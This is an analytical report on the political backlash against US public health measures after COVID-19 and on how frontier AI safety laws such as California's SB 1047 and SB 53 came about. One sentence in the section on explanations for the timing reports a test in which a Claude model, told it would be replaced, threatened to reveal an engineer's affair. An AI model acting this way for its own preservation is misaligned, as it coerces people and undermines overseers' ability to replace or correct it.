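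The contents of the laws matter more than their number. Pennsylvania's amendment leaves every measure available if the legislature agrees to extend the emergency. This is easy to defend as a democratic correction, although a legislature may be slow to act or out of session. Other laws remove a measure altogether. North Dakota banned statewide elected officials and the state health officer from requiring masks, and Kansas took away the governor's power to close businesses in a public health emergency (Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials’ Authority* (2021)). Such bans would also apply to a disease much deadlier than COVID-19, or to one that masks stop more effectively.

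Denmark added a check on its epidemic powers without giving them up. In late 2020, Danes protested for days against a bill that would have given the health minister broad and lasting authority over epidemics. Parliament rewrote the bill, and the law it passed in February 2021 kept strong measures available but let a parliamentary committee block them.

No American emergency since 2021 has been severe enough to show how many deaths the state limits could cause. Most of the limits will probably still be in force when one is, since the thermostatic model suggests that rules adopted when public feeling is strongest can outlast that feeling. In 2025, Trump signed an executive order shifting responsibility for disaster planning from the federal government to states and localities. This made the limits more important, because states now have more to do in an emergency and some have fewer legal powers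 to do it.

### Officials who left

The backlash included harassment of public health officials, some of whom left their jobs. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward et al., 2022) found that 57% of the local health departments that responded to a survey had experienced harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. It also identified 222 officials nationwide who left their positions in that period. Harassment accompanied 36% of these departures, though exhaustion and retirement may have contributed too.

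Replacing such people has been difficult. Jay Varma, a physician and former director of a pandemic research centre at Cornell, said 20% to 30% of posts were vacant at many local health agencies (Healio, *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*, 2024). The threat of violence also outlasted the emergency. In August 2025 a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his ill health fired hundreds of rounds at CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer. By May 2026 CDC had lost more than a quarter of its staff, but most of that loss came from the Trump administration's dismissals and buyouts, so it was only indirectly a result of the backlash.

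### The lapse of the 2006 Act

Republicans and Democrats in Congress continued to cooperate through most of the pandemic. In December 2022 they passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act and a law on global health security, with strong support from both parties (Ripon Society, 2023). Republicans took control of the House of Representatives the following month. Nine months later, both parties let the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act lapse, although Congress had renewed it twice.

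The first dispute over renewal was about drug shortages. Democrats wanted to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more authority to address them. In July 2023, a House committee approved the renewal bills on a party-line vote, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The committee's senior Democrat accused its Republicans of letting their party's far right dictate policy, and the Republican in charge of renewal said that Democrats were "acting like extremists" (Axios (2023)).

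Nineteen House Republicans wrote to the Speaker on August 2 that the bill should not reach a vote without reforms to protect Americans from "tyrannical, incompetent and largely unchecked public health bureaucrats". According to Healio, they wanted funding returned to pre-COVID-19 levels, limits on vaccine mandates and fewer Chinese-made goods in the national stockpile. The Republican Study Committee, a large group of House conservatives, made a similar case in more measured terms, blaming Congress in a memo for giving too much power to "unaccountable technocrats" (Washington Examiner's *Republican Study Committee lays out public health priorities*). If every Democrat opposed a bill, Republicans could lose only about four of their own votes and still pass it, so 19 defections would be more than enough to defeat it.

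The Act's core authorities expired at the end of September 2023. Congress nearly renewed them in a large spending package in December 2024, but dropped them and many other provisions after Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*). Hostility to health officials therefore contributed to the 2023 lapse, but the failure to renew in 2024 had more to do with how Congress packs unrelated measures into one bill at the end of the year.

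The lapse did less damage than one might expect, because Congress kept many of the programmes going through stopgap spending laws, and the grants to states and hospitals continued. The harm to companies' planning is harder to measure. Companies that develop drugs for rare threats have almost no customer except the government, so they need to know that its programmes will last.

On November 24, 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Neal Dunn introduced a new renewal bill. Dunn presented it mainly as a matter of national security, citing Ebola and Iran's nuclear ambitions (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors have about six weeks to pass the bill before they would have to reintroduce it.

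### Cancelled vaccine projects

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. The body's cells follow these instructions, and the piece they make trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Manufacturers can adapt a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions, so they can start production quickly. Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to speed up vaccine development, backed the technology, and the first mRNA vaccines reached the public in less than a year.

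In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, ended 22 federal mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He said the vaccines did not protect well against upper-airway infections. COVID-19 vaccines did become much worse at preventing infection as the virus changed, but they continued to reduce severe illness and death, which would matter most in a deadly pandemic. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad called the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress.

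Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before 2020, but the pandemic helped give him a national following and a place in government. The cancellation came three months after the administration withdrew Moderna's award for pandemic flu vaccines.

mRNA vaccines have survived in the commercial market. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, then changed course and put it before an advisory panel in June (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). The panel supported it unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. But companies can sell seasonal flu vaccine every winter, while only governments buy vaccines for pandemics that have not started, and the cancelled federal money was for work on those vaccines.

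### The WHO and the Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021 political leaders from every region called for a treaty that would bind countries to work together on pandemics (The Independent Panel, *IGWG 6 Statement*, 2026). As negotiators for the World Health Organization (WHO) drafted it, opponents in the United States and elsewhere warned that it would let the WHO override national governments and order lockdowns. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to reject it.

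The text that countries eventually agreed contradicts the warning, because it denies the WHO any authority to change national laws, ban travellers, impose lockdowns or require vaccination. Some critics more reasonably objected that a binding agreement like this should go to the Senate for approval. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024, but countries adopted amendments to the existing International Health Regulations that month (The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026)).

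On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and to stop negotiating its pandemic agreement. He had begun a withdrawal in July 2020, but Biden reversed it. The order accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic and charging the United States far more than China. Even the Independent Panel, a group of experts set up at the request of WHO members, had concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency about a week earlier.

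The United States' withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. The WHO lost its largest funder and cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth. The United States lost its vote and its assured access to the networks through which countries report outbreaks and choose strains for flu vaccines. American scientists can still exchange information with foreign colleagues, but these informal contacts are a weak substitute early in an outbreak, when a government may be reluctant to share what it knows.

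The WHO's members adopted the agreement without the United States on May 20, 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but the WHO says none can sign or ratify it until countries finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

The annex is meant to settle a grievance that led Indonesia to stop sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007. Companies abroad could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the system would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during an emergency, at least half of that as a donation. In return they would get rapid access to samples and genetic sequences.

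Countries disagree about how to enforce the exchange. At talks in September 2026, developing countries demanded binding contracts with drug makers (Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African countries have proposed that samples and data stay under the control of the country or region that collected them, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Some other negotiators think manufacturers could obtain the sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that finding data is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

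Delegates also had yet to agree on which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026)). They were due to present a draft to the World Health Assembly in May 2026 but asked for more time (Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). After another round in November, they recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

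The sovereignty campaign helped take the United States out of the agreement, but it does not explain this delay. The countries still negotiating are arguing over who gets vaccines, a dispute that began well before COVID-19.

### The false alarm of 1976

Governments can also lose trust by acting on a warning that turns out to be wrong. In early 1976 a strain of swine flu infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. President Gerald Ford announced in March, on the advice of CDC director David Sencer, that the government would try to vaccinate every American. The Democratic-controlled Congress quickly provided $135 million.

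The virus never spread beyond the base. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received a dose by mid-December. By then doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it, or more than 400 in total. In a real pandemic, that risk would have been small compared with the danger of the disease. Without one, the vaccine had no benefit to offset the risk, and officials halted the campaign. Sencer lost his job early the next year.

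Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the next health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They did not fault officials for taking the threat seriously, but criticised them mainly for treating whether to make a vaccine and whether to give it to everyone as a single decision. The government could have made and stored the doses, then decided what evidence of spread would justify using them. It would still have paid for vaccine that nobody needed, but no one would have been paralysed.

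This advice also applies to many of the disputes of 2020. Officials had to close schools before they knew much about the virus, but they could have announced from the start what evidence they would need to reopen them. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign damaged the government's reputation without splitting the country by party, perhaps because a Republican president and a Democratic Congress had backed it together. It also didn't stop later governments from acting. Congress paid to expand flu vaccine manufacturing after the avian flu alarm of 2005 and funded a mass vaccination campaign against H1N1 in 2009.

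### Osterholm's case for a commission

In his 2026 commentary, written after a Senate hearing with Fauci, Osterholm called the hearing "painful in its futility". He thought senators had repeated familiar arguments about past decisions and largely ignored how to prepare for the next pandemic. He wants Congress to create an independent, bipartisan commission with a fixed deadline, modelled on the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. It would examine which decisions worked, how officials should use emergency powers and which investments paid off. He doesn't want the commission to wait until the virus's origin is known, because he doubts that anyone will find conclusive evidence.

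CDC set a precedent for the audit proposed by CIDRAP's director when it invited outside experts to examine its performance and publicly admitted serious failings. Some people who put less of the blame on funding also support the idea. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center, called for a similar audit in 2024 and said the country's problems were probably as much about government effectiveness as about money.

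Politics is the main obstacle to a national COVID-19 commission. It would have to judge two presidents and fifty governors, many of them still in politics, whereas the September 11 commission investigated an attack by a foreign enemy. Congress considered including a COVID-19 commission in the PREVENT Pandemics Act but dropped it from the final version. A House subcommittee investigated for two years, but its Republicans and Democrats published separate reports in December 2024.

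## Which AI safety rules were adopted as public attention rose?

Public attention to AI rose after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four years, governments adopted several frontier AI rules, which legally require developers of the most capable AI models to take steps such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. Governments were not responding to a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, because AI has not yet caused one.

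Support for regulating AI grew quickly among local US officials after the launch. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

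Members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and state legislators proposed 191, more than five times as many as in 2022. Only 14 of the state bills became law that year. The state laws that Hatz and colleagues list cover police use of AI, profiling and faked political advertisements, not catastrophic risk. Kingdon's framework would suggest that people can agree that AI is a problem while defining the problem differently.

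### Two letters, a summit and Biden's order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to civilisation, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no specific commitments, which probably made it easier to sign.

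The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration created no legal duties, but Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models.

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on a Korean War-era law on defence production. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Trump could do this without Congress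 because Biden had issued the order without Congress. Concern about AI was no lower in January 2025 than when Biden signed the order.

Parts of the order survived after it ended. State legislators copied its threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their own bills, and the American testing institute continued under a new name.

### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, in April 2021, before the surge of public attention. The proposal covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, and contained almost nothing on models that can do many different tasks. National governments began discussing such models in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Most of the detailed duties on developers of these models were added after the release, in 2023.

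France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes late that year, partly to protect European start-ups. They failed, and the duties took effect in August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any risks found, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

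The rules on high-risk uses were the core of the original proposal, and most were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were late. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

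### California's first attempt

California, where most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters, has tried twice to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. They had similar aims but differed greatly in the duties they proposed and the publicity they received, which makes them the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this history.

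Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and in June 2024 no known model met that description. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. They then had to assess the trained model, and could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power had to check who their customers were.

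The bill drew a huge amount of media and lobbying attention, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, and Pluribus News noted coverage abroad. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported.

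Misunderstandings about the bill spread along with the publicity. By June the committee's staff felt they had to explain that it would not create a licensing system and that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. In August Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

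In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict on harmless uses of large models.

### The second attempt

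Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener then added transparency requirements based on their report to his new bill, SB 53, which had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as enacted. It draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and on the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

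| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
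| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 57–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

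SB 1047 allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first offence involving the cheapest model it covered, and $30 million for a repeat offence. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million, even for a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions.

Organised opposition shrank even more than the penalties. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered against SB 1047. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had amended the bill further. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta and OpenAI spoke approvingly of it after Newsom signed it, though trade groups with some of these companies as members had urged him to veto it (Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

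### What did the controversy do?

One view is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it was controversial. His stated objection, that the bill covered only the largest models, is hard to take at face value, because he later signed SB 53, which has the same limit and a revenue threshold that makes it narrower. The California Chamber of Commerce raised his objection against SB 53, pointing out that his own experts had warned against rules based on a developer's size. But SB 53 was much less demanding than SB 1047 and had far fewer opponents. Shortly before the veto, Newsom had also said that California dominated AI and that he did not want it to lose its competitiveness.

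That suggests the lobbying mattered, but companies facing a ban on releasing some models and penalties in the tens of millions of dollars would have fought the bill whether or not newspapers covered it. Publicity may have helped them by drawing in politicians such as Pelosi, who had no vote on a state bill. But it did not turn the legislature against SB 1047. Votes against the bill in the state Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, but votes against SB 53 rose similarly, from none to eight, with much less publicity.

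The largest cuts to SB 53 came at the least public stage, so controversy is a poor explanation for why the bill was weakened. In late August 2025, a committee that decides in private which bills may proceed released a weaker version, and more amendments followed on September 5. Over the summer the bill lost its requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and its protection for contractors who blow the whistle. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to report the theft of a model unless someone was hurt as a result. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

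When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had requested each change and why, a spokesperson said they could not answer. But his communications director said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had all taken part in the talks. This process resembles what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

The controversy probably helped make the second law possible. Newsom had told a large audience that safety rules were necessary, so vetoing a bill based on his own experts' report would have been awkward. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) repeatedly credits that report. Anthropic's letter of support contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the old one, and companies may have found SB 53 acceptable partly because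 they had seen the earlier bill. MultiState had expected the veto to push state legislators towards consumer protection bills in 2025, but those mostly stalled.

SB 53 may also have succeeded for reasons unrelated to publicity. By 2025 the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing those commitments into law. Companies that already do what a rule requires can comply at little extra cost. Because there are only two bills to compare, and they differed in content as well as publicity, we can't know how SB 53 would have fared if Wiener had proposed it first.

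### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. In September, before the act reached Governor Kathy Hochul, San Francisco Public Press suggested that it might have withstood the industry's lobbying better than California's bill. Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

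The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish safety frameworks, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act had attracted less national coverage than SB 1047 but still lost most of its penalties, which is another reason to think lobbying weakened these laws more than publicity did. Hochul was also deciding on the bill just as Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, so matching California may have looked safer.

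Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Ten months earlier, Wiener had given up an audit requirement to get California's SB 53 passed. Once companies have to comply with frameworks in two large states, a third state can build on those frameworks and add a duty, even one that California dropped.

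### The fight over preemption

Congress has passed no frontier AI rules, but its members have repeatedly tried to block state rules through preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Supporters say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. They have a point about cost, since a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

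In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill was using a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, so senators had to connect the ban to money. The Senate Commerce Committee, led by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, tied it to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said that later wording still put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk for states that enforced their AI laws.

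Opposition came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Most of these opponents were not worried about catastrophes. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and stop AI from imitating the voices of musicians, many of whom live in her state. She complained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to legislate on these subjects and that the states had done so instead (Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*).

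Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that cut the ban to five years. She accepted it and then withdrew her support over a weekend, after critics objected that the compromise would not protect children. She and Cantwell proposed removing the ban altogether, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so early on July 1, 2025.

That margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it, because he had already lost. Later that day, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*). With a majority that thin, Republican leaders could not have passed the bill if they had lost even a few senators over AI.

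Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. A draft executive order leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently held it back while Congress considered another moratorium. Congress again failed to pass one, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), and Trump signed the order on December 11.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) targeted state AI laws indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but keep state rules on child safety, data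 centres and state governments' own use of AI.

Concerns about child safety had helped defeat the moratorium, so exempting child safety laws removed one source of opposition. The order has no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. It also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, a description someone could try to apply to safety frameworks. The task force began work in January 2026, the month SB 53 came into force, but Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that the order does not itself invalidate any state law.

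The next attempts to preempt state laws offered safety rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later introduced the pandemic preparedness renewal, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how they are used. It would also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year.

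The bipartisan federal draft defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as California's law, 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage. Its penalties are heavier, at up to $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million instead of $1 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two safety groups still opposed it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to loss of control, but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

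*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September three senators, Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were considering a stronger bill that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. SB 1047 would also have banned unsafe releases, but it let the developer make the first judgement. The senators' bill would also override state laws. The senators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests.

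Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Why blocking is easier than agreeing

The members of the July 2025 coalition could want entirely different laws, as long as they agreed that having no moratorium was better than having this one. A governor defending his state's powers, a senator defending musicians and a group worried about engineered viruses could all vote or lobby against it without discussing what should come next.

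Passing a law would have forced them to discuss it. Suppose that of 100 legislators, 40 care most about protecting children, 30 about catastrophic risks and 30 about the rights of states. All 100 will vote against a ban on state AI laws. If someone proposes a federal law on catastrophic risks that overrides the states, the 30 who defend state powers will oppose it, and the 40 will ask what it does for children. Even some of the 30 who wanted such a law may decide that it isn't worth overriding the states, as Carson and Steinhauser did.

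American legislative procedure also makes federal safety rules harder to pass. Outside the budget process, a bill usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, passage by the House and the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these points. Most Republican supporters of federal safety rules have wanted them to preempt state laws, and most Democrats have refused preemption unless the federal rules were strong. Meanwhile, the state laws stay in force. This has helped preserve frontier AI rules, partly by accident, since many of the people who saved them were focused on other issues.

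### Abroad, a narrower agreement

International commitments have not grown with public attention. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, although both had signed the one at the Bletchley summit.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Al Jazeera reported that two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a nonbinding appeal for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with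 independent oversight.

### Other explanations for the timing

Most of these rules came after public attention rose, but the timing does not show that attention caused them. "Attention" here mainly means that of journalists, experts and officials, who were paying far more attention to AI than voters were. Hardly any Americans name technology in Gallup's open question, so legislators were not responding to strong demand from voters.

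Advances in AI are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a more capable model both makes news and gives officials a direct reason to act. Hatz and colleagues could not separate ChatGPT's effect on local officials from other influences in the same year. The documents behind SB 53 rely heavily on technical evidence. The committee's analysis describes a test in which a Claude model, told that engineers would soon replace it, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned similar results when his company endorsed the bill (KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Legislators who read such evidence might have acted even if newspapers had ignored it.

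Incidents explain less, because no state law followed a mass-casualty event caused by AI in the way that the Oil Pollution Act followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Test results are at most near misses, which fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event poorly. Developers produced much of the test evidence themselves, so legislators partly depended on companies to publish unflattering findings about their own products.

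Lobbying explains what the rules contain better than when they passed. It helps explain why California and New York both ended up with a $1 million penalty, and why Europe delayed its high-risk rules. But most of the industry would have preferred no laws, so lobbying cannot easily explain why any of them passed.

Party control explains the end of Biden's order and helps explain which states passed AI laws. By late 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws of this kind, and Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three. National attention cannot explain the difference between states, because legislators in all fifty saw the same news about AI. Party control is not a full explanation either, since Democrats ran several other states that passed nothing similar, and a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. California and New York also had legislators,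 Wiener and Alex Bores, who had focused on AI safety and had a bill ready.

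## Is AI becoming a voting issue and a partisan one?

Before the US elections of November 3, 2026, candidates across the country campaigned on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. AI companies, their investors and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress. Democrats then won both houses by wide margins. Commentators have since cited the results as evidence both that AI swayed votes and that it hardly mattered, and there is polling to support each view.

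### How 56% and 1% can both be right

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that only 1% in his post-election poll named AI as what drove their vote, which put it last among the options (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

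Voters in the exit poll could rate several issues as major factors, while Cygnal's figure is the share who put AI ahead of everything else. A woman in Ohio who is angry about prices, wants to punish President Trump and has heard that a new data centre will raise her electricity bill might call data centres a major factor but say that prices drove her vote. If 56 in every 100 voters answered as she did, the exit poll would report 56%, but none of those voters would count towards Cygnal's figure.

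The subject of the questions may have differed too. Gage describes the exit-poll question as being about AI and data centres, whereas Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as being about AI data centres. CBS reports that these were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. If the question was about AI data centres, someone could answer "major" while thinking only of one being built nearby. The CBS result also only weakly confirms NBC's, because American networks have long pooled their exit-poll interviews.

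Other polls put AI well below the leading issues. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, and the most common answer was the cost of living. In an Associated Press poll, about half of voters called the cost of living crucial to their choice, and about half said the same of government corruption (EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026)). About four in ten said they had voted to oppose Trump.

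Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argued that even 3% was a large change, since hardly anyone would have given that answer in 2024. A small group can matter in a close race, but only if its members change sides. If all 3% had switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would have moved by 6 points, compared with 0.6 points if only a tenth had switched and the rest had already preferred the Democrat. None of these polls measured how many people switched.

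### Forty-one local votes

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what people think about data centres than candidate elections are, because voters are not also judging a candidate. Voters in ten states decided 41 such measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them or eased their construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have applied to other developments.

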